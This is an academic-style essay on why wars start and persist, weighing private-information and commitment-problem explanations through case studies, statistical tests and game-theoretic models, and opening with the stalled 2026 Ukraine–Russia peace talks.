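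Sticher's *Why a Settlement in Ukraine Remains Out of Reach* calls Putin's original miscalculation a textbook case of imperfect information, but gives other reasons why the two sides still hadn't settled after each learned how committed the other was. Each side needs an agreement that the other won't use to prepare for further gains, so Ukraine insists on security guarantees. Putin also needs something he can present as a victory, while Ukrainians don't want to reward the invasion.

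Russia's demands have not consistently risen and fallen with its military success either. In autumn 2022, just after losing a large area in the northeast, it declared the annexation of four more Ukrainian provinces, parts of which it did not control. If Russia had been adjusting its demands only to what it learned from the fighting about its prospects, it should have asked for less.

The informational account can still hold if the sides disagree about something that battles reveal slowly, such as how long Russia can find recruits or how long the West will pay. The latest fighting leaves room for such disagreement. NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Russia had lost the initiative across the front by 1 November 2026. Smart and Pfarrer (2026),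 in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, cite the same institute's estimate that Russia gained just under 20 square kilometres that month. They also cite a Ukrainian estimate of 68,104 Russians killed or seriously wounded. Kostenko (2026), in *Ukrainian Forces Retook 88 km² in November*, reports that Russia lost ground on balance, but by either count the front barely moved. Russia has also stepped up its air attacks, with three daytime strikes in a row on Kyiv and other cities in early December, according to Bern (2026), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*.

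American mediators brought the two sides together in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. The talks produced no breakthrough, and by 4 December there was no date for another round (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). Ukraine says it would accept a ceasefire on the current front line. The Kremlin says the aim should be peace, not a temporary truce (RBC, 2026, *Four NATO Countries Call on Russia over Ukraine*). American officials have given different assessments. *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports* (Hyatt, 2026) reports that the secretary of state told NATO diplomats that Russia was not serious, while the envoy Jared Kushner spoke of very positive progress on security guarantees.

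Russia may be stalling because it still expects Ukraine or its backers to tire, which would mean the two sides disagree about how long Ukraine can hold out. It may also fear that Ukraine would use a truce to rearm. In that case, security guarantees for Ukraine are part of the difficulty. A guarantee strong enough to protect Ukraine from another invasion would also free it to ignore its promises to Russia, so easing Ukraine's fear of a broken deal would increase Russia's. The small outlet YAC News, in *Russia demands talks on crippling NATO before Ukraine ceasefire* (2026), reports that Russia wants to discuss NATO's return to its 1997 positions before any ceasefire. Russia also demanded that return in December 2021.

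## Comparative studies of how wars between states end

The stalled talks over Ukraine raise the question of whether long wars continue because the two sides still disagree about who would win or because they don't trust each other to keep a deal. A single war can't settle this, so several scholars have compared the endings of many wars. If the bargaining model is right, whatever prevents a deal during a war is often what prevented one beforehand.

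If private information caused the war, fighting should reveal it, because an army can't fake its strength in battle. The convergence prediction is that fighting therefore brings the two sides' terms together until they can settle. In the earlier example of mutual optimism, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.76 and B puts A's chance at 0.48. Suppose that continuing the war would mean losses equivalent to 0.1 of the territory for A and 0.15 for B. If a lost battle lowers A's estimate to 0.68, A will accept 0.58 of the territory and B will concede up to 0.63. They still disagree about A's chance of winning, but both would now accept any deal that gives A between 0.58 and 0.63.

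If a commitment problem caused the war, learning doesn't help end it in this way. A state that attacks because it will be weaker next year still has that reason after a battle that goes as both sides expected. The bargaining model predicts that it will fight on until it has removed the threat, or until something can hold its enemy to a settlement.

The best way to tell why a side fought is to look at how its demands change after it loses a battle. A side that fought because it was too optimistic should ask for less, whereas a side that fears its opponent would break a peace agreement may go on demanding as much as before.

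### Reiter's cases

In *How Wars End*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2009) combines the two accounts. A side will usually try to end a war as costs rise and its confidence falls. But in an article for the website Rorotoko, he explains that a side may ignore the costs and its doubts about winning, and hold out for unconditional surrender, if it expects its enemy to use the peace to prepare another attack.

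According to a 2011 review by Slantchev, Reiter counts about a quarter of the wars between 1815 and 1992 as "absolute", meaning that the winner annexed the loser or imposed a new regime on it. Reiter gives four reasons why a side that distrusts its enemy might settle for less than absolute victory. It may lose hope of winning, or expect the costs to escalate sharply. It may capture something, such as strategic territory, that leaves the enemy less dangerous, or a third party may guarantee the settlement. Slantchev finds these reasons plausible but doesn't see why the two sides have to fight first, since they could divide the strategic territory or find a guarantor without a war.

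The book covers more than twenty episodes from six conflicts, including the American Civil War, the Soviet-Finnish wars and Germany's last year of the First World War. Each chapter starts from a puzzle about its conflict, as the introduction to an ISSF roundtable on the book notes. Wars that puzzle historians are likely to be ones in which simple learning failed. Such cases can show that fear of a broken peace sometimes keeps a war going, but not how often.

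In early September 1950, North Korean troops had the UN army pinned in the southeastern corner of Korea. Reiter points out that Truman decided to pursue the conquest of North Korea before the fighting turned in the UN's favor. If Truman had based his terms on recent battles, he would have demanded less. Distrust explains the decision better, because restoring the old border would have left North Korea free to attack again. But Truman approved the orders only four days before the landing at Inchon, which MacArthur was already preparing, so he may have expected a victory.

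Truman gave up the goal of conquering North Korea after China intervened. He had no more reason to trust North Korea than before, so distrust alone can't explain the change. Conquest was now likely to require far greater sacrifices, which is one of Reiter's four reasons for accepting less.

For the last 15 months of the Korean War, only disagreement over exchanging prisoners prevented a ceasefire. The UN side held far more prisoners than the communists did. Reiter argues that the United States refused a full exchange because it would have strengthened the communist armies and tempted them to break the peace. Slantchev, who reviews Reiter's book alongside Elizabeth Stanley's *Paths to Peace* (2009), knows of no evidence for this, and neither does Stanley. She shows that Truman publicly promised to let prisoners choose whether to go home, without thinking through how the communists would react.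 In her account, Stalin was benefiting from the war and kept China in it until he died in March 1953.

Slantchev doubts that Stalin could have forced China to keep fighting in the Korean War. He tentatively offers a third explanation, that the war was useful to Mao at home until President Eisenhower threatened to extend it to China. He uses it to argue that scholars can easily interpret a war's history to fit theories as general as these.

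Korea suggests an answer to Slantchev's own objection. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops from South Korea in 1949 and signed a defence treaty with it only in 1953. Fighting the war persuaded the United States to give the guarantee that made a limited peace bearable, which it had not offered before.

Japan looks like a clearer failure of the convergence prediction, though uncertainty about American resolve may partly explain why it fought on. Reiter writes that many Japanese leaders knew by the Guadalcanal campaign of 1942 that the war was lost, yet Japan refused to negotiate for years. A government can know that it would lose a fight to the finish without knowing whether its enemy is willing to bear the losses of one. Some Japanese leaders hoped that heavy casualties would lead the United States to offer better terms, and American victories did not settle whether they would.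 The Allies also left Japan little to negotiate about, since Roosevelt had announced in January 1943 that he would accept only unconditional surrender.

Defeat threatened Japan's leaders personally too. In 1948 the Allies hanged seven of them for war crimes.

### Leaders who can't afford to lose

In *War and Punishment*, Hein Goemans (2000) accepts that two sides will fight until they know enough about each other to agree on the probable outcome. But he argues that leaders also care about what will happen to them after the war, which depends on the kind of government they lead. He applies this theory to the First World War.

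Suppose a losing leader can accept a modest defeat now, or fight on with a 20 per cent chance of victory and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. For the leader, losing office is a harm of 3, and prison, exile or death is a harm of 10. Any leader can expect one of the harsher punishments after a disaster, so fighting on has an expected harm of 8. An elected leader who would only lose office after a modest defeat should settle, and so should a dictator strong enough to stay in power after one. The leader of a mixed regime may be too weak to suppress opponents but have no safe way to leave power. If even a modest defeat would bring prison, exile or death, that leader should fight on for any chance of victory.

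Imperial Germany was a mixed regime, with an elected parliament but a government that answered to the Kaiser. In March 1918 it launched a huge offensive in the west instead of offering terms that its enemies might have accepted. This looks like a desperate leader's gamble, but a power shift could explain it equally well, because Germany had reason to attack before American troops arrived in France in strength.

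A broader test gives Goemans little support. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, uses 77 wars to test whether partly democratic states are especially slow to end wars they are losing. They fought about as long as fully autocratic states, while democracies settled sooner. The test is indirect, however, because he measures how democratic a state is, not what happens to its leaders after they lose power.

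### Why a few wars become so destructive

Weisiger mainly asks why a few wars do so much more damage than the rest. He studies 103 wars between states since the Napoleonic era. Half lasted about four months or less, while the 10 per cent that were both long and intense caused 86 per cent of the battle deaths.

He expects commitment problems to account for most of these extreme cases. Intense fighting should correct false optimism quickly, so a war caused by false optimism can be long or intense, but not both.

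Since he can't observe fear of decline directly, he measures how far the balance of power moved in the ten years before each war, using an index of population, industry and military strength. If A is the side that lost ground, the score is

shift = 1 − (A₂/B₂) ÷ (A₁/B₁),

where 1 marks the start of the decade and 2 the end. If A was twice as strong as B at the start and one and a half times as strong at the end, the score is 0.25, close to the median of 0.24.

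With other characteristics held at typical values, Weisiger's estimates for a small shift (the tenth percentile) and a large one (the ninetieth) are:

| | Small shift | Large shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median length of war | under 2 months | about 6 months |
| Chance of lasting over a year | about 6% | over a third |
| Chance of over 100,000 battle deaths | well under 1% | about 10% |

The difference is greater for negotiated endings. After a small shift in power, the typical war reaches a settlement in about three months, but after a large shift, fewer than a quarter of wars do so within two years. Large shifts also make conquest come sooner, perhaps because states that fear decline take military risks to remove the threat. This would be difficult to explain if power shifts simply made wars harder to finish.

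Without the control variables, the estimated effect of power shifts is in the same direction but is not statistically significant. The measure is also an imperfect guide to what states feared. It gives a low score to the Crimean War, though Britain worried that Russia would take Constantinople, and a high score to Vietnam's war with Cambodia, though Weisiger finds no clear evidence that either side feared decline.

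A more basic problem is that rapid change can create uncertainty as well as fear, as Japan's army reforms did before 1904. A large power shift might therefore make a war longer because the two sides have more to learn about each other.

Outside intervention may be part of the explanation too. Shirkey's *Which Wars Spread?* also measures commitment problems by power shifts before the war, and finds that these problems make other states more likely to join. Wars that other states join tend to last longer. Weisiger controls for the number of major participants, so intervention is unlikely to be the full explanation.

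His evidence that states learn from fighting is weaker. Intense wars tend to be shorter, but the relationship is no longer significant once he separates settlement from conquest. He argues that commitment problems hide the effect, and finds that intense wars settle faster when the earlier power shift was small, though this result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. His measure of intensity is also a problem because it is the rate at which soldiers die over the whole war. A war that opens with its heaviest fighting and ends early will therefore look intense whether or not anyone learned from it.

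Weisiger drew three of his case studies at random from different groups of wars, to avoid choosing only cases that suited his argument. The case from the group of long, intense wars was the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, in which Paraguay probably lost more than half its population fighting Argentina and Brazil. This war ranks in the top quarter for the shift in power that preceded it. One random case can't prove much, but it is a fairer test than a war he already knew would fit.

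Weisiger identifies a second kind of commitment problem, which he thinks explains demands for unconditional surrender. A state that fears decline attacks a rival because it mistakenly believes the rival is hostile. The victim knows it had no hostile plans, so it takes the attacker's explanation for a pretext and wrongly concludes from the attack that the attacker is aggressive by nature. No deal with the same government then looks safe, which makes peace harder. He includes the Pacific War among his examples.

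### Learning battle by battle

Weisiger (2016) notes in *Learning from the Battlefield* that theorists still disagree about how, and how much, news from the battlefield promotes settlement. Data on whole wars can't resolve this very well because they don't show what happened during the fighting. For this reason, Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, analysed 379 battles between 35 pairs of opponents in twentieth-century wars.

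He compared two versions of the informational account. If battles reveal who would win a long war, each extra day of battle should make peace more likely. If battles mainly expose states that were bluffing about their resolve, many wars should end early, when the bluffers give up, and the remaining wars should be hard to end.

The second version fits better. The chance that a battle would be the last rose over the first 30 to 40 days of battle and then fell for a long stretch. After 250 to 300 days, the two sides were less likely to stop than they had been at their first battle. The chance rose again only in the longest contests, perhaps because one side was exhausted. Surprising victories had no statistically significant effect, which doesn't fit well with the idea that leaders respond strongly to unexpected news.

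The chance of peace can fall over time even if fighting doesn't make any particular war harder to end. Suppose half of all wars have a 50 per cent chance of ending each month and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. In the first month, 30 per cent of the wars end. In the second, only 24 per cent of the remaining wars do, because more of the wars with a 50 per cent chance have already ended. Ramsay's pattern could therefore reflect a mixture of short wars caused by optimism or bluffing and long wars with some other cause, much as Weisiger argues, though the pattern doesn't show what that other cause is.

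The downward part of the curve is also based on few cases, because each pair of opponents has only one final battle and few pairs fought that long. When Ramsay controls for war and decade, the relationship keeps its shape but is not statistically significant. His data cover mainly Western powers and Israel, and leave out naval battles such as Tsushima, which many historians consider important to the outcome of the Russo-Japanese War.

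Days of battle are also only a rough guide to what leaders know. In *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, Irajpanah (2023) looks for uncertainty in the wording of 188 American intelligence estimates. She finds that analysts were at least as uncertain about rivals of equal strength as about unequal ones, although informational theories imply that unequal rivals should create more uncertainty.

### Can slow learning explain long wars?

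Powell argues that the informational account explains why wars start better than it explains why they last for years. Private information can keep a war going only while each side is still unsure of something important about the other, which is often hard to believe after several years of fighting. He cites figures for 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, of which 17 per cent lasted three years or more. His objection therefore applies to a minority of these wars, but to a much larger share of civil wars.

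He also objects that the standard informational models assume peace whenever both sides know everything, so in those models learning can only remove the reason for war. They leave out wars that continue because the two sides have learned enough about each other to see that no deal would satisfy both.

Some theorists reply that rational learning can be slow or can even make war more likely. In *Slow to Learn*, uncertainty about how much one side wants to conquer the other can persist while the two fight and bargain, because that side's behaviour doesn't fully reveal its aims. Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, shows that a limited amount of unreliable news about relative strength can raise the risk of war, although enough news will eventually lower it.

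The first territorial example shows how uncertain news about resolve can have the same effect. A makes its harsh demand only if it thinks the chance that B is irresolute is more than one in three. If A puts the chance at 30 per cent, it does not make the harsh demand and there is no war. A then receives news that is equally likely to raise its estimate to 45 per cent or lower it to 15. If the estimate rises, A makes the harsh demand, and B fights 55 per cent of the time. The news therefore raises the overall risk of war from zero to 27.5 per cent, even though A interprets it correctly.

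These models show that the informational account is compatible with long wars. To explain a particular long war this way, a historian would still have to identify what the leaders didn't know and show that they remained unsure of it.

*Assessing the Bargaining Model of War Termination*, a master's thesis by Brown (2008), uses the Philippine-American War of 1899–1902 to test predictions about military strength, negotiations, regime type and the stakes. Brown concludes that the evidence casts doubt on the bargaining model and gives some support to its rivals. The war is a small independent test because it is much less famous than most of Reiter's cases and falls outside the usual lists of wars between recognized states.

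After losing the conventional fighting in 1899, the Filipino army turned to guerrilla warfare instead of giving up. Many Filipino leaders hoped that William Jennings Bryan, who opposed annexation, would win the American presidential election of November 1900. They needed to know how long American voters would support the war, and they couldn't learn this from their defeats. A defender of the informational account could therefore argue that it explains this war too. But if the account can explain both a side that gives up after losing its battles and one that fights on, how a side responds to defeat is not much of a test of the account.

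### When the two causes overlap

These studies mostly try to match each war to its main cause, which is difficult when war aims change. American aims in Korea went from restoring the border to conquering the North and back in less than a year. A scholar who knows how the war ended may treat the final aim as the one that mattered all along. Weisiger tries to limit this problem in his case studies by relying on what leaders said in private and checking it against what they did.

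A war can also begin for one reason and continue for another. A government may attack because it expects an easy victory, and the attack may convince its victim that the government's promises can't be trusted. The attacker may lose its optimism after the first defeats, while the victim remains distrustful. A researcher who looks only at why the war lasted so long would blame a commitment problem, even though better information might have prevented the war.

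## Statistical tests using measures of shifting power and hidden information

Studies of how wars end compare wars with each other. To learn why wars begin, researchers also need disputes that ended peacefully, and some measure of what separated the two groups. Private information is the hardest factor to measure because governments try to hide it.

### The limits of prediction

Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* builds an argument on this difficulty. If some visible condition regularly led governments to misjudge each other and fight, rational governments would notice the pattern and adjust their demands until it disappeared. Only surprises would then cause wars, and an outsider who knows no more than the governments couldn't predict those either. Gartzke therefore places war in the error term, the part of an outcome that the measured variables in a statistical model leave unexplained.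 He compares a government to an archer who allows for everything that regularly affects the arrow and still misses, for reasons that differ from shot to shot.

In Gartzke's example, states A and B dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost A $20. Only B knows its own cost, and we can suppose it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50. In his solution, A demands $75, the most that a B with the average cost of $25 would concede. B fights if its cost is below $25 and concedes otherwise, so war is as likely as peace. He concludes that a researcher could identify every crisis with the ingredients for war and still do little better than chance at predicting which ones would turn violent.

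But a demand of $65 is better for A. B will accept it 70 per cent of the time, so it is worth $54.50 to A on average, compared with $52.50 for a demand of $75. The chance of war is then 30 per cent rather than 50, and it depends on conditions that researchers might be able to measure. For example, if B's cost could be no higher than $30, A would demand $55 and the chance of war would fall to about 17 per cent. If B's cost could still be as high as $50 but war cost A $40, the chance would be 10 per cent.

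The example therefore supports a narrower claim than Gartzke's. Nobody with only A's information can tell which kind of opponent B is. But anyone who knows the costs and the range of uncertainty can work out the average risk, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

Gartzke accepts that the average risk of war can vary, and he expects fewer wars between states that are less uncertain about each other or better able to signal resolve. He also allows that researchers may know something that one of the participants did not, but he warns against circular reasoning, such as inferring that a state was resolved from the fact that it fought. He agrees that statistical models are good at identifying the many pairs of states that have no quarrel or no means of fighting, which means a model can look impressive mainly because it predicts peace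 between such pairs.

His argument is a bigger problem for case studies. If the same conditions sometimes lead to war and sometimes don't, the outcome of a single crisis can't confirm or refute a theory. This is a good reason to be cautious about comparisons such as the one between Iraq and North Korea. But documents can show what leaders believed and would have accepted, even if war broke out partly by chance.

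### Are commitment problems really rare?

The preceding points concern private information, and Gartzke uses a separate argument to set commitment problems aside. Most preventive wars eventually end in a settlement. If the two sides can foresee it, he argues, they should agree to it beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. If they can't foresee it, the obstacle is uncertainty, not a commitment problem. If no settlement could hold, the war must be a fight to the finish, which few governments would risk.

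The weak step is the assumption that two sides can agree in advance on whatever a war would produce. A state that has crippled its rival in a war no longer needs to trust it. The rival could offer to cripple itself instead, but it then couldn't stop the other side from demanding more. So even if both sides foresee the war's result perfectly, they may be unable to reach it by agreement.

Gartzke admits that he is only asserting that such wars are rare and intense. Weisiger later found that large power shifts tend to precede the longest and bloodiest wars, which fits the claim that such wars are intense. Whether they are rare depends on how often governments fear decline, which researchers have to measure.

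Gartzke's objection doesn't apply to measures of shifting power, because a power shift can cause a war even when both sides see it coming. A measure built from public information can therefore predict preventive wars.

### Forecasting power

Weisiger's measure covered the previous ten years, but a leader considering a preventive war cares about the years ahead. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, therefore built a statistical model to forecast states' future power. They find that when one state in a pair has a rising expected chance of winning a future war, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it.

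The direction of this result favors the theory of preventive war, which explains why the rising state should be the one attacked. The uncertainty that comes with rapid change might also cause wars, but it doesn't explain that pattern.

The forecast is still the researchers' estimate, which may differ from what leaders expected. A forecast based on observable trends would probably not have shown the Iraqi power shift that American officials feared in 2003. Random errors like this usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. A more serious problem is that something else may cause both the growth and the war. For example, a government that plans to expand may build up its army, and its neighbours may attack because they fear those plans. They might have attacked even if the balance of power had stayed the same.

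### Secret alliances

In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub use secret alliances, later revealed by archives, as a sign of hidden strength. A state will tend to be too confident if its opponent has a secret ally.

In the first territorial example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning and B will concede up to 0.75 of the territory. Suppose that one B in ten has a secret ally, which cuts A's chance to 0.3 and means that B will concede only up to 0.45. A should still demand 0.75, because B will accept nine times out of ten, but A will then fight every B that has a secret ally. A historian who had read the secret alliance treaties could predict all of these wars, even though A could not have known which disputes would lead to them.

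*Essays on Information and Conflict*, Lindsey's 2016 doctoral dissertation, reviews these tests. It reports that Bas and Schub found more war where there were secret alliances. It also cites a 2004 study by Brian Lai, who found that crises were more likely to end in war when states mobilized in secret.

Lindsey's main objection is that states which ally or mobilize secretly may do so because they already intend to fight, in which case the secret would not be the cause of the war. He adds that a secret advantage may make the state that holds it overconfident, an error that the rational version of the theory excludes.

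Other researchers have tried to measure uncertainty more generally, with conflicting results. William Reed (2003) assumed that states of equal strength are the most uncertain about each other, and found that more uncertainty went with more war. An earlier study by Bas and Schub (2014) based its measure on the global balance of power and found that more uncertainty went with less conflict.

The bargaining model is consistent with both findings, because in it more uncertainty can make war either more or less likely. For the same reason, neither finding gives the model much support. A better test would require predicting in advance which disputes uncertainty makes more dangerous.

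### Admirals who could sail away

Lindsey's own test does not measure beliefs. He studies battles between sailing fleets, in which an admiral who disliked his chances could usually try to escape. An admiral lost little by retreating, because he gave up only a stretch of sea and governments seldom punished retreat. But the escape could fail, because fleets had similar speeds and a change in the wind could decide the chase.

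Admirals did weigh the odds before battle. In 1690 the Earl of Torrington, who commanded 56 English and Dutch ships in the Channel, sighted 75 French ships. He and his officers agreed to avoid battle, but the Queen ordered them to fight whatever the odds. They lost badly at Beachy Head, and a court martial later acquitted Torrington.

Suppose that, judging by their guns, one fleet has an expected strength of 60 and the other 40. Each fleet's true strength may be up to 30 higher or lower, with every value in that range equally likely, and only its own admiral knows it. In Lindsey's model, if battle and retreat themselves cause almost no losses, each admiral fights when his fleet's true strength is greater than the enemy's expected strength. The fleet with more guns therefore fights if its true strength is between 40 and 90, and the fleet with fewer guns fights only if its true strength is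 between 60 and 70. When both choose to fight, each has an average strength of 65, so counting guns no longer helps to predict the winner.

If the fleet with fewer guns is trapped, it has to fight however weak it is. Its average strength is then only 40, and the side with more guns should usually win. Lindsey therefore predicts that guns will matter a good deal when one side could not avoid the battle, but not when both sides chose it. (Fey and Ramsay's argument against mutual optimism doesn't rule these battles out, because a fleet that wants to avoid fighting can't be sure of getting away.)

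He tests this on 92 British battles fought between 1650 and 1833 with at least four ships on each side. In 34 of them both sides chose to fight. In the other 58, at least one side was running away, guarding a convoy, trapped or under orders to fight regardless. In those 58 battles, having 60 per cent of the guns instead of 50 meant capturing or sinking about 15 per cent more of the enemy's fleet. In the 34 battles that both sides chose, the same advantage meant capturing or sinking only about 1 per cent more.

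Poor data on strength can't easily explain the contrast, because if guns were a bad measure of strength, they should have failed to predict the results of both kinds of battle. The admirals also seem to have judged their chances well, since when only one side chose the battle, that side came out about five ships ahead on average. This supports the idea that rational commanders can both be optimistic because each knows something the other doesn't.

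The result for chosen battles is imprecise because there are only 34 of them. Lindsey's margins of error include both no effect of guns and an effect of about 9 per cent of the enemy's fleet. The abstract of a later version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019), claims more cautiously that visible strength is "substantially less predictive" in battles that both sides chose.

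Another possible explanation is that an admiral who was free to sail away before a battle could often sail away during it, once he saw that he was losing. Losses would then stay low whichever fleet was stronger, and guns would appear not to matter even if neither admiral had been optimistic. Historians' verdicts on who won should be less vulnerable to this problem than counts of ships lost. But the difference between the two kinds of battle was statistically significant only when Lindsey adjusted losses for the size of the fleets, not when he used those verdicts or the raw number of ships lost.

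The setting removes commitment problems almost completely, because two fleets that sail apart have no agreement to keep. This makes the test unusually clean but also limits how far its results apply to wars. A government that avoids a war usually has to concede something its rival wants, which may create a commitment problem. Lindsey notes that at least a third of these battles involved more than 1,000 casualties and that some decided the fate of nations, so the admirals were certainly making serious decisions, but they were not bargaining over terms.

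### Democracy as a source of information

Uncertainty may also depend on how a country is governed. Democracies almost never fight each other, a pattern scholars call the democratic peace. Lake and Wan credit the political scientist Kenneth Schultz with explaining it through the openness of democratic politics. An opposition party has good reason to criticize a government's threat to use force if voters don't support it, so when the party backs the threat, foreign leaders learn that it is probably serious.

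Schultz's *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* compares this idea with the older one that democracy keeps the peace by making war politically risky for leaders. The two ideas imply different reactions to a democracy's threats. Suppose half of autocracies and half of democracies are willing to fight over some issue. If every autocracy threatens to fight, half of those threats are genuine. If open debate stops three quarters of the unwilling democracies from bluffing, 80 per cent of democracies' threats are genuine, and their targets should be more inclined to give way.

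Now suppose that democracy does nothing to prevent bluffing but gives leaders so much to lose from war that only a third of democratic governments are willing to fight. A democracy's threat is then genuine only a third of the time, and its target should be more inclined to resist.

Schultz found in records of past military disputes that states resisted democracies less often, which favours the informational account. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser dispute this evidence in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). They point out that many of the disputes in such records involve no threat, and that a state that doesn't respond with force has not necessarily conceded anything. In their own set of 210 threats, threats by democracies were no more successful than others.

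Even if Schultz is right about threats, democracy measures information only indirectly. Democracies may differ from other states in their wealth, allies and attitudes to war, any of which could affect how other states respond. The democratic peace also has rival explanations, such as shared norms against settling disputes by force.

### How well have researchers measured the two mechanisms?

In wars between states, commitment problems are measured better than private information. Researchers can observe and forecast much of what makes a country stronger, then check whether its rivals attack. Their main difficulty is showing that leaders made similar forecasts and acted on them. For private information, the cleanest statistical evidence comes from naval battles. The evidence from wars relies on indirect measures such as secret treaties, equal strength or democracy, each of which may also affect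 the risk of war in ways unrelated to private information.

*Empirically Assessing the Bargaining Theory of War* (2017), a review by Gartzke and Paul Poast, observes that the theory spread because its logic was compelling, and that systematic tests lagged far behind.

A poor measure can easily hide a real cause. Suppose private information raises the chance that a dispute ends in war from 10 to 20 per cent, and is present in half of all disputes. If a measure classifies disputes correctly 60 per cent of the time, war would follow 16 per cent of the disputes it classifies as involving private information and 14 per cent of the rest. In a sample of 200 disputes, that is about 16 wars against 14. Chance could easily produce that difference, so a researcher who found no effect would have learned very little about whether private information matters.

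Stronger evidence for commitment problems also wouldn't count against private information. Lindsey argues that data on wars between states can't separate the two mechanisms, because wars can happen without optimism and because models that combine both mechanisms make different predictions from models of either one alone. The statistics can't yet show which mechanism causes more wars.

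## Selection effects and models estimated from crisis data

Researchers who study crises and wars can use only the disputes that escalated that far, and governments decide which ones do. A state that expects to lose a confrontation can give in quietly beforehand, so the states that end up in crises are not typical. This distortion, called a selection effect, can hide important causes.

### Which disputes become crises

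Suppose 80 strong states and 80 weak ones each face a demand from a rival. In each group, 40 states score 0 for resolve, 20 score 1, 10 score 2 and 10 score 3. Strong states get one extra point. A state with a total of 2 or more refuses the demand, which starts a crisis. A state with a total of 3 or more also holds out to the end.

| | Strong states | Weak states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face a demand | 80 | 80 |
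| Refuse it, starting a crisis | 40 | 20 |
| Hold out to the end | 20 | 10 |

Strong states are twice as likely to hold out. But a researcher who looks only at the crises will see half of each group give way, and may conclude that strength makes no difference. The weak states in those crises make up for their weakness with resolve. They all have a resolve score of at least 2, while half of the strong states score only 1.

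Strength can even appear to make states more likely to give way. If 24 states in each group scored 1 for resolve and 6 scored 2, 60 per cent of the strong states in crises would give way, compared with only 38 per cent of the weak ones.

Researchers often respond to this problem by limiting their conclusions to the cases they studied. *Strategy and Selection in International Relations* (Signorino 2002) explains why that doesn't help. The caveat works if a researcher picks cases by a possible cause, such as by studying only European states, but not if cases enter the sample for reasons related to the outcome. In the example, one more point of strength would make every weak state in a crisis hold out. Strength therefore matters even for the states in the sample, although comparing them shows no effect.

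Selection might also explain why Downes and Sechser found that democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other states. If a democracy's threats are unusually believable, many targets may give in before it threatens them openly, leaving mostly stubborn targets in the data. But researchers could explain away any disappointing result this way, so they need to model the selection instead of just mentioning it.

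The usual statistical remedy for selection effects adds a second equation for how cases entered the sample. Signorino tested it on simulated data in which states anticipated each other's choices and unmeasured influences linked their decisions. Ignoring the anticipation distorted the estimates more than ignoring the linked influences did. The usual remedy worked better than a model that included only the anticipation when states knew almost nothing about each other's preferences, but not otherwise.

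### When each side anticipates the other

Many statistical studies of war use logit regression, which estimates how much each measured condition raises or lowers the odds of war. In its usual form, a condition that raises the odds in one case raises them in every case. In 1999 Curtis Signorino objected that this restriction is inconsistent with the theories researchers use logit to test, because in those theories each side acts on what it expects the other to do.

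Suppose a state is deciding whether to attack. It gains 4 if its target gives in, loses 4 if the target resists, and gets 0 if it doesn't attack. It usually takes the better option, but factors that researchers can't observe sometimes change its decision. A common model sets the probability of attack at 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is the expected gain from attacking. If the target resists with probability r, then u = 4 − 8r.

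| Chance that the target would resist | Chance of attack | Chance of war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 96% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 4% | 4% |

War is rare when the target nearly always gives in. It is also rare when the target nearly always resists, because hardly anyone attacks such a target. A researcher would therefore find that firmness leads to war if the data covered mostly weak-willed targets, and that it prevents war if they covered mostly firm ones.

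In *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models*, Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) show that ignoring strategic interaction amounts to leaving relevant variables out of the regression, so collecting more data doesn't fix the problem. They also find that logit can go wrong when the researcher studies only the decision to attack, where each variable either only raises or only lowers the probability of an attack. Under ordinary conditions, logit can show a real cause as having no effect, or an effect in the wrong direction. Signorino and Tarar (2006) regard earlier statistical tests of deterrence theory as highly problematic because deterrence depends on what each side expects the other to do.

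Signorino's original evidence came from simulations. He generated data from a simple crisis game, so he knew the true causes, and then analysed the data with logit. Some results were the reverse of the truth, and the estimated probabilities could be far from the real ones. The simulations prove that the error can be serious, but they don't measure how serious it is in any particular study of real wars.

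He also reanalysed a well-known game by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, whose 1992 book was unusual in systematically testing a game-theoretic model of war. Using a method that allowed for anticipation, he found at best modest support for the game. In *The Behavioral Origins of War*, Bennett and Stam compared the major explanations of war and reported that other variables outperformed those from the game. These results count against this game, which differs from Fearon's.

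In 2007, Clifford Carrubba, Amy Yuen and Christopher Zorn proposed what they considered a simpler solution. They suggested that researchers first work out from the game how the outcome should change when one condition changes, and then test that prediction with a properly specified regression. In the example above, this could mean a regression that lets the chance of war rise and then fall as the target becomes firmer. Signorino answered in *On Formal Theory and Statistical Methods* (2007) that their procedure was no simpler than his own, and that he and his colleagues had already introduced the estimators that Carrubba, Yuen and Zorn proposed.

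Researchers need the game to know what pattern to look for under either approach, so the two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. A suitable regression can show that the pattern exists. Estimating the game also gives the payoffs behind the pattern, if the game is right.

### Estimating the game itself

Structural estimation uses data to estimate the payoffs and beliefs in a game, assuming that the data come from the game's equilibrium. Suppose a challenger chooses whether to demand a prize from a target. If it makes the demand, the target concedes or resists. If the target resists, the challenger fights or backs down.

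The prize is worth 2 to each side. War is worth −1 to the challenger and −2 to the target. Leaving the target alone is worth 0 to the challenger, and conceding is worth 0 to the target. A challenger that backs down incurs an audience cost of 1. An audience cost is the penalty a leader suffers for backing down in a dispute before the opponent does, such as lost support at home. Both sides choose between their options by the same formula as before.

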